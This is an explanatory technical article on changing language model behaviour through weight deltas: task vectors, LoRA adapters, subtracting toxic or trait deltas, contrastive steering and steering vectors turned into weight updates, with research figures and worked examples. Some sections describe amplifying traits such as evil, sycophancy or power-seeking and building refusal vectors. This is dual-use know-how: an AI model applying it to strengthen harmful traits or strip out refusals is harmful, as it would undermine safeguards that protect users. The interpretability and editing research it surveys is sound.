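# Steering a language model's behaviour by adding small changes to its weights

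## What a delta update is

A delta update is a set of numbers added to the weights of a trained language model to change its behaviour. Adding one can make a model refuse a kind of request it used to answer, lose a verbal tic or take on a different tone, without retraining it from scratch. The name comes from the Greek letter Δ, the usual mathematical sign for a difference, because a delta is the new weights minus the old ones. Because the delta is separate from the model, people can store, share, strengthen or remove it.

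### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a stretch of text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a typical large model. Most of the computation is multiplying these vectors by matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever a user types. The vectors passing through the model are called activations, and they change with the input.

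A single matrix multiplication inside a layer has the form

output = W·h + b

where h is the activation vector that comes in, W is the weight matrix, and b is a bias, meaning a vector that the layer adds whatever the input is. (Many recent models have no biases, in which case b is zero.) Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of all the entries of h, with one row of W supplying the weights. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 numbers therefore holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, and a model with several billion weights has a couple of hundred matrices of various sizes.

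Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token and alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), describes how the layers communicate through the running vector, which it calls the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix multiplication, computes something, and adds the result back through another. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A change to one matrix can therefore affect the rest of the computation,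 which is probably part of why small deltas can have large effects.

### Every fine-tune leaves a delta

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Developers show the model examples of the text they want, measure how badly it predicts them, calculate which way to change each weight to reduce the error (the gradient), and move the weight slightly that way. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Some versions use a score for the model's own answers instead of examples. Either way, the result is a second model with the same arrangement of matrices but slightly different numbers in them; for example, a weight of 0.31 may have become 0.29.

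Subtracting the old number from the new one gives −0.02 for that weight, and for the whole matrix

ΔW = W_new − W_old

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, define "delta parameters" this way. They write that the effects of post-training (all training after the first general phase) are "fully reflected" in them. This has to be true, because two models with the same architecture and identical weights compute the same function, so any change in behaviour from fine-tuning must come from the difference between their weights.

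Once the delta is available, anyone who also has the base model can build a whole range of models from it:

W' = W + λΔW

λ is the strength of the update. At λ = 1 the formula gives exactly the fine-tuned model, and at λ = 0 it gives the base model. A value of 0.5 moves the weights half as far as training did, 2 moves them twice as far, and a negative value moves them in the opposite direction. Each changed matrix has its own ΔW, and people usually apply one λ to all of them.

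Every fine-tune yields a delta, including a fine-tune that alters every weight in the model, so saying that a method "uses a delta" distinguishes it from few others. Methods differ in how far they restrict the delta and how they obtain it. A developer can leave the delta free to change everything, confine it to one matrix, or force it into a simple mathematical shape. The developer can train the delta with gradients, subtract one existing model's weights from another's, or calculate it from measured activations. These two choices are largely independent. For example, a delta of the simplest possible shape can come from a training run or a formula.

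The terminology is unsettled, and several similar terms are easy to confuse. *Delta Tuning* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for all methods that train only a small number of values. The delta rule is an old method for training a single-layer network, in which each weight changes in proportion to the output error and the input. In ordinary software, a delta update is a download that contains only the changed parts of a program. Learned prompt prefixes are trained vectors that developers place in front of the input or of a layer's activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes them with the parameter-efficient methods, but they leave the model's weights unchanged.

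### What a delta does to a layer's output

The effect on a single layer follows in one line. Put the changed weights into the layer's formula and multiply out:

(W + λΔW)·h + b = W·h + b + λΔW·h

The first two terms on the right are the layer's original output, so the update changes the output by λΔW·h. For a given input h, doubling λ doubles this change. The change also depends on h, so the same delta can greatly change the layer's output for some inputs and leave it unchanged for others.

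For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and leave out the bias. Let the delta be ΔW = uvᵀ, with u = (0, 1) and v = (0.5, 0). This matrix has 0.5 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by an input h gives u scaled by the number v·h. For the input (2, 1), v·h is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so at λ = 1 the delta adds (0, 1) and changes the output from (2, 1) to (2, 2). At λ = 2, the output is (2, 3). For the input (0, 1), v·h is zero, so the output stays the same at every λ.

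An alternative is to add the same vector u = (0, 1) to every output. Researchers do this with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with a behaviour. The table compares the two methods.

| Input | Delta, λ = 1 | Delta, λ = 2 | Fixed vector (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (4, 1) | (4, 3) | (4, 5) | (4, 2) |
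| (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 2) |

Suppose that the first entry measured how dangerous a request looks and the second how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The delta would then raise refusal in proportion to the danger and leave an input with a danger score of zero alone, whereas the fixed vector would raise refusal equally for a request for a recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions. The vectors in real models have thousands of entries, and a harmless request will rarely score exactly zero along v, so a weight delta is selective only to a degree. It also pushes an input with a negative score the wrong way, as the last row of the table shows.

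### From one layer to the whole model

The exact proportionality holds only at the layer that carries the delta. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why it does not extend to the final prediction. Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, but every later layer computes its own contribution from the altered stream, and those computations are non-linear. MLPs pass their values through a curved function, normalisation steps rescale the vector, and attention draws on the vectors of other tokens. Doubling λ may therefore double the final effect, barely change it, or make the model produce nonsense, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

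Deltas in several layers at once complicate matters further. If an earlier delta has already shifted a layer's input from h to h + d, the layer's output changes by

W·d + λΔW·h + λΔW·d

The first term is the old matrix acting on the shifted input, and the second is the change already given by the single-layer formula. The third exists only because both layers changed. Because d grows roughly in proportion to λ, the third term grows roughly with λ squared, so it is negligible at low strength but can become important at high strength.

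In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compare a weight delta with a fixed steering vector by working out how each activation begins to change as the delta's strength rises from zero. To a first approximation, the delta adds a vector to the activations, but that vector depends on the input. They average it over a sample of inputs to get the fixed vector with the smallest mean squared error. They also prove upper bounds on the errors from ignoring curvature and from averaging. The first bound grows with the square of the strength. The second is L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q bounds how quickly the added vector changes as the input changes.

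The two-entry example has no curvature, so only the averaging error remains. For the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1), the delta adds (0, 1) and (0, 0), which average to (0, 0.5). Used as a fixed vector, this average gives the first input half the change it needed and adds an unwanted change of the same size to the second. The mean squared error is 0.25. The inputs lie a distance of 2 apart and Q is 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.5, well above the true error. Kunda and colleagues report that vectors made by their method control behaviour more accurately than existing kinds of steering vector, both one behaviour at a time and in combination. An average of the delta's effect therefore seems good enough for many behaviours. It is least likely to be enough when the delta is meant to treat different inputs differently.

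### Three forms of the same change

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines weight changes and steering vectors in one formula by letting both the weight matrix and the bias change. The layer's output then changes by λ(ΔW·h + Δb), and the familiar methods differ in which parts of this formula they use.

| Form | What the layer computes | Change in output | Values in the update |
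|---|---|---|---|
| Changed block of weights | (W + λΔW)·h + (b + λΔb) | λ(ΔW·h + Δb) | d_in × d_out + d_out |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | (W + λBA)·h + b | λBA·h | d_in × r + r × d_out |
| Steering vector | W·h + (b + λΔb) | λΔb | d_out |

Here d_in and d_out are the lengths of the layer's input and output vectors, and r is the rank of the adapter, explained below. The first row covers changes to anything from a single matrix to the entire model (full fine-tuning). In their experiments, Xu and colleagues changed only the matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream. The formula also applies to the matrices inside attention layers.

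A steering vector can be treated as a weight delta that responds to a constant, even in a model without biases. Elhage and colleagues mention that if we give every activation vector an extra entry that always equals 1, a bias becomes an ordinary column of the weight matrix. In the two-entry example, we would lengthen the input to (2, 1, 1) and set v = (0, 0, 1). Then v·h is 1 for every input, so the delta always adds one copy of u.

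The three forms share the same algebra but are not interchangeable, and the algebra does not determine which values to put in them. The way a delta is obtained can matter more than its form, though how much depends heavily on the behaviour. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of filling in the same vector form on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. On a classification task about psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified model scored 50%, and a vector calculated as a difference of average activations reached 53%. Trained vectors of the same length reached 97 to 99%, close to the 99 to 100% of trained adapters and weight blocks. The gap was much narrower on a second test, which scored answers from 0 to 4 for power-seeking. There the unmodified model scored 1.87, the calculated vector 2.95, and the trained vectors 3.30 to 3.62. With all three forms, the model also loses some general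 competence as λ grows.

### Low-rank adapters

The low-rank adapter is the most widely used restricted delta. In 2021 Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original matrix W and train only a correction of the form

ΔW = (α/r)·BA

The matrix A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is a small number such as 8. The product BA is the same size as W, but its rank is at most r, which means its outputs are combinations of at most r independent vectors. BA is also the sum of r products of a column of B and a row of A, each like uvᵀ in the example above. A rank-8 adapter therefore computes eight weighted sums of the input, and each sum sets how much of one vector the layer adds. When r is 1, there is one sum and one vector, and the delta is called a rank-one update.

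Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. The developer fixes the factor α/r before training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses α = 32, which makes the factor 4 at rank 8. Dividing by r keeps the first steps of training nearly the same at any rank. The strength λ is a separate multiplier applied after training, and λ = 1 leaves the adapter as trained.

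An adapter needs r × (d_in + d_out) values. For the matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 the counts are:

| Delta | Values | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

A delta for a whole model is small only if its rank is low. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million values for a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. At rank 256 the total is 700 million, nearly a tenth of the model. The amount of training data largely determines whether a low-rank delta can hold what the model would have learned from full fine-tuning.

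### What "without full retraining" saves

Compared with full fine-tuning, training an adapter saves mostly memory. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives rough figures for fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. The weights take up about 14 gigabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adds about 56 gigabytes because it keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Gradients and a possible high-precision copy of the weights can add tens of gigabytes more. With an adapter, this extra memory is needed only for the adapter's own weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new version of the model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

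Because the files are small, one server can hold a single base model and many adapters, and answer different users with different versions. An operator who prefers a single model can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs no slower than the original, and subtract BA later to get W back. Ostermann and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning as hard to reverse, but keeping the delta makes reversal much easier.

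A low-rank adapter reduces computation by much less than it reduces the number of trained values. Thinking Machines Lab counts the multiplications for a square matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning needs N² to compute the output, another N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² more for the gradient of the weights. A rank-r adapter avoids only the last of these and adds 6Nr. For N = 4,096 and r = 8, the total is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning, even though the adapter has less than half a percent of the matrix's values. Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 25% on GPT-3. Raschka points out that the base model still has to fit in memory and run in full at every step. Training must also keep the activations for the backward pass.

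Making a delta still takes preparation. Ostermann and colleagues note that parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, rely on gradient-based training, so someone has to collect examples, choose settings and run the training. The two main ways to avoid a new training run are to subtract one existing checkpoint from another, or to calculate the delta from the model's activations on a set of example prompts.

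## Getting a delta by subtracting one model from another

Subtraction needs two checkpoints of the same model, one of which shows a behaviour more strongly than the other. Sometimes both already exist, because developers publish many fine-tuned versions of popular open models. Otherwise someone has to make the second checkpoint by fine-tuning a copy of the base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the difference between the two a task vector. The procedure is short:

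1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as toxic comments.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.
3. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, matrix by matrix, to get ΔW.
4. Build W' = W + λΔW for a range of strengths. A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative λ weakens it.
5. Test each version on examples kept out of the training, and keep the λ that works best.

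Adding the delta to the original model at λ = 1 only recreates the fine-tuned model, so addition is useful mainly at other strengths or on a different checkpoint. A negative λ subtracts the delta instead. To make a model less toxic, for example, a developer trains a copy to be more toxic and then subtracts the resulting delta from the original weights, which gives weights that no training run has produced. This is appealing because examples of a fault are often easier to collect than examples of everything the model should do instead.

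Both checkpoints must have the same architecture, since the subtraction pairs up individual weights. In all of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned copies also started from the same weights. The fine-tuning can be brief. In their image experiments, the delta's direction settled early, and the accuracy of a model with two deltas added levelled off after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They advise caution with high learning rates (larger weight updates), which hurt the combined models more than the individual fine-tuned ones.

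### The toxicity experiment

The best-known early test of negative strengths used GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019 that continue text but were not trained to follow instructions. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. They sampled 1,000 outputs from each version, using an opening phrase meant to provoke toxic text, and counted how many an automatic classifier labelled toxic.

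To check for damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic delta subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
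| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random delta of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic outputs from 48 to 8. Perplexity rose only slightly, partly because Ilharco and colleagues limited the rise. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The main result is therefore how much toxicity they could remove within that limit. The random delta changed nothing, so the effect depends on the delta's direction and not just its size.

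Gradient ascent trains the model on the toxic comments with every step reversed, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting them. This objective has no limit, and the model lost all ability to predict ordinary text, so its score of zero toxic outputs is meaningless. But the comparison with subtraction is a little unfair, because the strength of gradient ascent wasn't tuned. In a follow-up on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues moved the weights only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model, which gave a better trade-off than subtraction.

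Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more conventional remedy, removed less toxicity and raised perplexity more. Non-toxic comments probably resemble most of what GPT-2 already wrote, so they carry little information about what to avoid.

The effect was weaker in smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. All three models are tiny by today's standards, and perplexity on encyclopaedia articles is weak evidence of whether a modern chat model can still reason or follow instructions. The experiment showed that subtraction can work, but not that it works well on current models.

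### Why the opposite direction works

If the weights move only a little, each output of the model changes roughly in proportion to the movement:

f(x, W + λΔW) ≈ f(x, W) + λ ΔW·∇f(x, W)

Here f(x, W) is some output for the input x, such as the score the model gives to an insulting word. The gradient ∇f lists how fast that output changes with each weight, and the dot product multiplies each weight's change by that rate and adds up the results. Reversing the sign of λ reverses the change in output, so if adding the delta makes an insult more likely, subtracting it makes the insult less likely.

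Further from the base weights, curvature makes the effects of adding and subtracting a delta less symmetric. For example, if a delta scaled by λ changed a toxicity score by 10λ + 4λ² (made-up numbers), the changes at λ = 0.1 and λ = −0.1 would be +1.04 and −0.96, which are nearly equal and opposite. At 1 and −1 they would be +14 and −6. At −2 the change would be only −4, so subtracting more of the delta would have started to raise the score again.

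*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) found that this straight-line approximation does not fully explain how the method works in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Several researchers had supposed that it did, because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. The paper tested this by replacing each model with its straight-line approximation and applying the same deltas to it. When the deltas for eight classification tasks were added to one CLIP model, the real model averaged 71.4% accuracy and the approximation 57.1%, so the curvature that the approximation leaves out improved accuracy.

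Subtraction, by contrast, worked better in the approximation than in the real model. It lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 48.4% to 14.8% in the approximation and to 24.0% in the real model, with nearly the same accuracy on a control task.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a property they call weight disentanglement, which means that each delta changes the model's outputs on inputs from its own task and leaves all other outputs alone. They also conclude that the outputs don't have to change linearly with the weights. CLIP had this disentanglement to a useful degree close to its base weights, but randomly initialised models didn't, so it seems to come from pre-training. Interference between tasks grew once the deltas were applied at strengths above 1.

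### Training deltas that interfere less

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, developed a training method based on disentanglement, called TaLoS. By the formula above, a delta doesn't change the model's output for an input if ΔW·∇f(x, W) is zero for that input. Nobody can check this for every input in other people's tasks, so they looked for weights whose gradients are close to zero whatever the task. They score each weight by its average squared gradient on sample data, train only the lowest-scoring 1 to 10%, and freeze the rest. The resulting delta is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero.

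They tested whether the choice of weights depends on the task by deleting the 10% that scored lowest on one task, and accuracy on the other tasks held up. The method is a compromise, because weights with no influence would cause no interference but would also learn nothing.

TaLoS made subtraction more effective, and the gain was much larger for images than for text. In each test, Iurada and colleagues subtracted as much as they could while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task. The table gives average accuracy on the tasks they wanted to remove, so lower is better. T5-Large is a text model from Google.

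| Model | Original | Ordinary task vector subtracted | TaLoS delta subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (images) | 65.5% | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| T5-Large (text) | 51.7% | 41.5% | 37.2% |

They infer that language tasks are inherently harder to remove separately. A likely reason is that nearly all language tasks use the same vocabulary and grammar, whereas recognising satellite photographs and reading house numbers have less in common.

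According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge or abilities), subtraction is effective in theory when the unwanted task is unrelated to the tasks worth keeping or contradicts them. It is more difficult when the tasks are related. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that control robots, subtracting a skill's delta suppressed that skill but did not reliably preserve the others.

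Subtraction should also work poorly when the base model already shows the behaviour strongly, as when a developer wants to remove a habit that appears in almost every answer. Fine-tuning then changes the behaviour little, so the delta gives no clear direction to reverse. Across their image tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction reduced accuracy less when fine-tuning had improved it less. For such cases, they suggest adding a delta from gradient ascent instead.

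### What else the delta contains

Examples of a behaviour also teach a model their format, length and subject matter, and the delta includes all of this. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) show how much this can matter. They made ten task vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the high end and one for the low end of each "Big Five" personality trait. Each fine-tune used 10,000 example dialogues. They then interviewed the edited models using a 44-item personality questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

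As the strength λ of the added delta rose from 0.1 to 2, trait scores rose with it, with a correlation above 0.9, and agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9. Strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond the fine-tuned model's level, while scores on an instruction-following test stayed stable.

Subtraction at full strength gave these scores:

| Trait | Base model | High-trait delta subtracted | Low-trait delta subtracted |
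|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait delta lowered the score for all five traits in Sun and colleagues' figures, although it should have raised the score and their text says it did. The edited models had also started to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Their explanation is that all ten deltas contain the same conversational habits and emotional expressions, so subtracting any of them damages the model's ability to hold a natural conversation.

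If the two effects add, half the sum of the two changes gives a rough estimate of the shared part's effect, and half the difference gives one of the trait's effect. For openness, the changes are −1.96 and −0.80, so the estimates are 1.38 points for the shared part and 0.58 for the trait. The estimate is larger for the shared part in all five traits.

### Removing the shared part

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, met the same obstacle when they tried to reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on two collections of toxic text, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, to get two toxic deltas. They also gathered public fine-tunes of the same base model on unrelated topics, including physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. Anything a toxic delta shared with the deltas from these models was presumably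 not toxicity.

The method finds the part common to two deltas by comparing the directions in which each can change a layer's output. For each delta, the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions. The projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The product of the two projections, P₁P₂, leaves a direction unchanged if it belongs to both deltas and reduces it to zero if it belongs to only one.

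For example, suppose a toxic delta can change the first and second entries of a three-entry output, and a physics delta can change the second and third. The projections have diagonals (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and zeros elsewhere. Their product has the diagonal (0, 1, 0), so the deltas share only the second entry. Removing the toxic delta's effect on that entry leaves a delta that changes only the first.

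The directions of real deltas rarely line up this neatly. The eigenvalues of P₁P₂ (the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change) equal the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, meaning the angle is less than about 23 degrees. They remove the shared part from the toxic delta, repeat this for the other fine-tunes, and subtract what remains from the model. The comparison is informative only if each delta uses fewer directions than the layer has, because a full-rank delta can change the output in every direction, so all of the other delta's directions would count as shared.

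The control score in the next table is the average of four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages. The last row has two control scores because each toxic delta produces a separate edited model.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
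| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole task vector removed two-thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but it barely helped on ToxiGen and lowered the control score by 4.4 points. Damirchi and colleagues attribute this to the shared part, which damages other abilities before the subtraction is strong enough to remove the toxicity. Subtracting only the unique part reduced ToxiGen toxicity by 47 points, or 59%. An earlier editing method, Model Surgery, scored 39.9 and 5.2 on the two toxicity tests and 34.9 on the control tests, so the new method was clearly better only on ToxiGen.

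The result depends on which other models go into the comparison. Control scores held up best with the full set of fine-tunes and worst with only two, both chat models. This makes sense because the method can protect an ability only if some other delta in the set reveals it.

The *SoK* survey describes another way to clean a delta before subtracting it, in which researchers fine-tune several times with different settings and keep only the entries that have the same sign every time. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a method called UNLEARN to make the delta orthogonal to those of related tasks, then subtracts a blend of the cleaned and original deltas.

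### Subtracting the opposite fine-tune

A more direct approach is to make the shared part cancel. Developers fine-tune one copy of the model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, and then take the difference:

ΔW = W_trait − W_opposite

This subtraction does not use the base weights, though both copies start from them and the developer adds λΔW to them at the end.

Suppose that the first entry of a delta is the change responsible for the trait, and the second is everything that any fine-tune on this kind of text would teach. The trait fine-tune gives (2, 3) and its opposite gives (−2, 3). Subtracting the first delta from the model on its own would remove 3 units of general conversational skill along with 2 units of the trait. The contrastive difference is

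(2, 3) − (−2, 3) = (4, 0)

which changes the trait alone. It is also twice as long in the trait direction, so λ = 0.5 has the effect of one ordinary dose.

The shared part cancels completely only if it is the same in both deltas. If the second run moved the weights only 60% as far, its delta would be (−1.2, 1.8) and the difference would be (3.2, 1.2), leaving 1.2 in the shared entry. Raising λ multiplies this leftover along with the trait, so at λ = 6 the shared entry changes by 7.2. Developers therefore have reason to match the two runs as closely as they can.

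Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger named this method contrastive weight steering in 2025. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) built such deltas for three traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they combined 20 questions with five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that bring out the trait and five that suppress it. They sampled ten answers to every combination, giving 1,000 on each side, and used a language model to discard answers that were incoherent or did not fit their side. Because the same model answers the same questions on both sides, much of what a model learns from the two sets should be the same.

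They then trained a rank-32 adapter on each set, together with the model's input and output embeddings, for at most 100 steps. Each run could stop early at its own best checkpoint, so the two may have trained for different numbers of steps. Each adapter's matrices have to be multiplied together before the subtraction, giving B₁A₁ − B₂A₂, because subtracting the thin matrices first and multiplying afterwards gives a different result. The difference between two rank-32 adapters can have a rank of up to 64.

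Perin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 20 and chose the one that produced the strongest trait while keeping answers reasonably coherent. The chosen strengths were 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10 to 18 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary task vectors usually work best at strengths below 1. The much larger values here were presumably needed because the short training runs produced small deltas.

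The two runs can match even more closely when the training data are preferences. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. They trained one copy of the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Both copies were therefore trained on the same text. They made one contrastive delta for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and added both to the base model at λ = 1.

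On Llama-3.1-8B, a scoring model rated the resulting model 2.00 for helpfulness, ahead of the best of four rival training methods at 1.81. The resulting model got 3.25 for harmlessness, well behind the same rival's 5.57. Liang and colleagues could still adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining, by changing the two strengths.

An ordinary task vector requires one fine-tuning run for each new trait, and a contrastive difference requires two. Perin and colleagues calculated deltas without any training, and these gave broadly comparable control while generally doing less damage to other abilities.

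## Calculating a delta from activations, without training

Developers can calculate a weight change from the model's activations instead of fine-tuning. They run the model on contrasting prompts, measure how its activations differ, and find a weight change that shifts the activations in the direction of that difference. This requires only forward passes, so it takes little more memory than ordinary use.

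### Making a steering vector

The measured difference is called a steering vector. The simplest method, Activation Addition, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, using a pair such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over many examples, which Ostermann and colleagues describe as more robust. Any single pair of prompts also differs in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging reduces the influence of those differences.

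Perin and colleagues start from the same two filtered sets of answers that they used for contrastive fine-tuning, one for showing a trait and one for suppressing it. They then take these steps:

1. They run the model over each prompt and its answer, and record the output of the module they plan to change at every token of the answer.
2. They average these outputs over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers in each set.
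3. They subtract the average for the suppressing set from the average for the trait set.

If the two averages were (5, 2, 7) and (5, −1, 7), the steering vector would be (0, 3, 0). Whatever the sets have in common cancels, as it does between two opposite fine-tunes, but any difference between them stays in the vector, whether or not it was intended. For example, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a refusal vector by comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. That vector probably contains some of the difference between harmful and harmless subjects as well as the difference between refusing and helping.

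### Turning the vector into a weight change

A weight matrix can absorb some changes to its output exactly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of removing a direction d, where d has length 1. Subtracting d(dᵀW·h) from the output W·h has the same effect as replacing the matrix with

W' = W − ddᵀW

Adding a fixed steering vector is different. A matrix without a bias always turns a zero input into a zero output, so no change to its entries can add the same vector to every output. A rank-one update comes closest:

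ΔW = s·qᵀ

For an input h, this adds s multiplied by the number q·h. The difficulty is choosing a row q that makes q·h positive on the inputs that matter.

Perin and colleagues build q from the matrix itself. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures the input along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a singular value σᵢ (never negative), and writes it in a direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, and so are the uᵢ. Let μ be the module's average input on the example answers, and let s̄ be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. The update, which they call a training-free task vector, is

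ΔW = s̄·qᵀ, with q = sign(μ·v₁)σ₁v₁ + sign(μ·v₂)σ₂v₂ + …

So q combines the directions that the matrix responds to, each weighted by how strongly the matrix responds to it. The signs make every term contribute a positive amount when the input is μ.

For example, take W = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the average input is (1, −1), the signs are plus and minus, so q = (3, −1). With the steering vector (0, 1), the update is

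ΔW = [[0, 0], [3, −1]]

Applied to the average input, it gives (0, 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = (0, 4), a push in the steering direction.

### What the formula guarantees

Perin and colleagues prove three properties of this construction. The first, which they call norm matching, is that ΔW has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as W. In the example, both norms are √10. The norms always match because s̄ has length 1 and the squared length of q is the sum of the squared singular values, which is also the squared norm of W. The strength λ therefore gives the size of the change as a fraction of W's norm, whatever the layer's scale.

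A small fraction can still have a large effect, because the whole change is concentrated in one direction. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix had equal singular values σ. Its norm would be 64σ, so at λ = 0.05 the delta would multiply the length of an input along q by 3.2σ, while the original matrix would multiply the length of any input by σ.

The steering property guarantees that the delta never pushes the average input against the steering vector. The size of the push is q·μ = σ₁|μ·v₁| + σ₂|μ·v₂| + …, and none of these terms is negative. The delta can still push individual inputs the wrong way, as it does in the example for the input (0, 1), where q·h = −1.

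The last property is linearity. If two deltas use the same average input, adding them gives the same result as adding their steering vectors and applying the formula to the sum without rescaling it. If the average inputs differ, the deltas may have different rows q, and the results may not match. Suppose a second trait has the steering vector (1, 0). With the same average input as the first trait, its delta is [[3, −1], [0, 0]], and the two deltas together push (1, −1) by (4, 4). If the second trait's average input were (1, 1) instead, its row would be (3, 1), and the combined push on (1, −1) would be (2, 4), which is half as large in the second trait's direction. Perin and colleagues estimate a separate average for each trait, so linearity is only approximate in their experiments.

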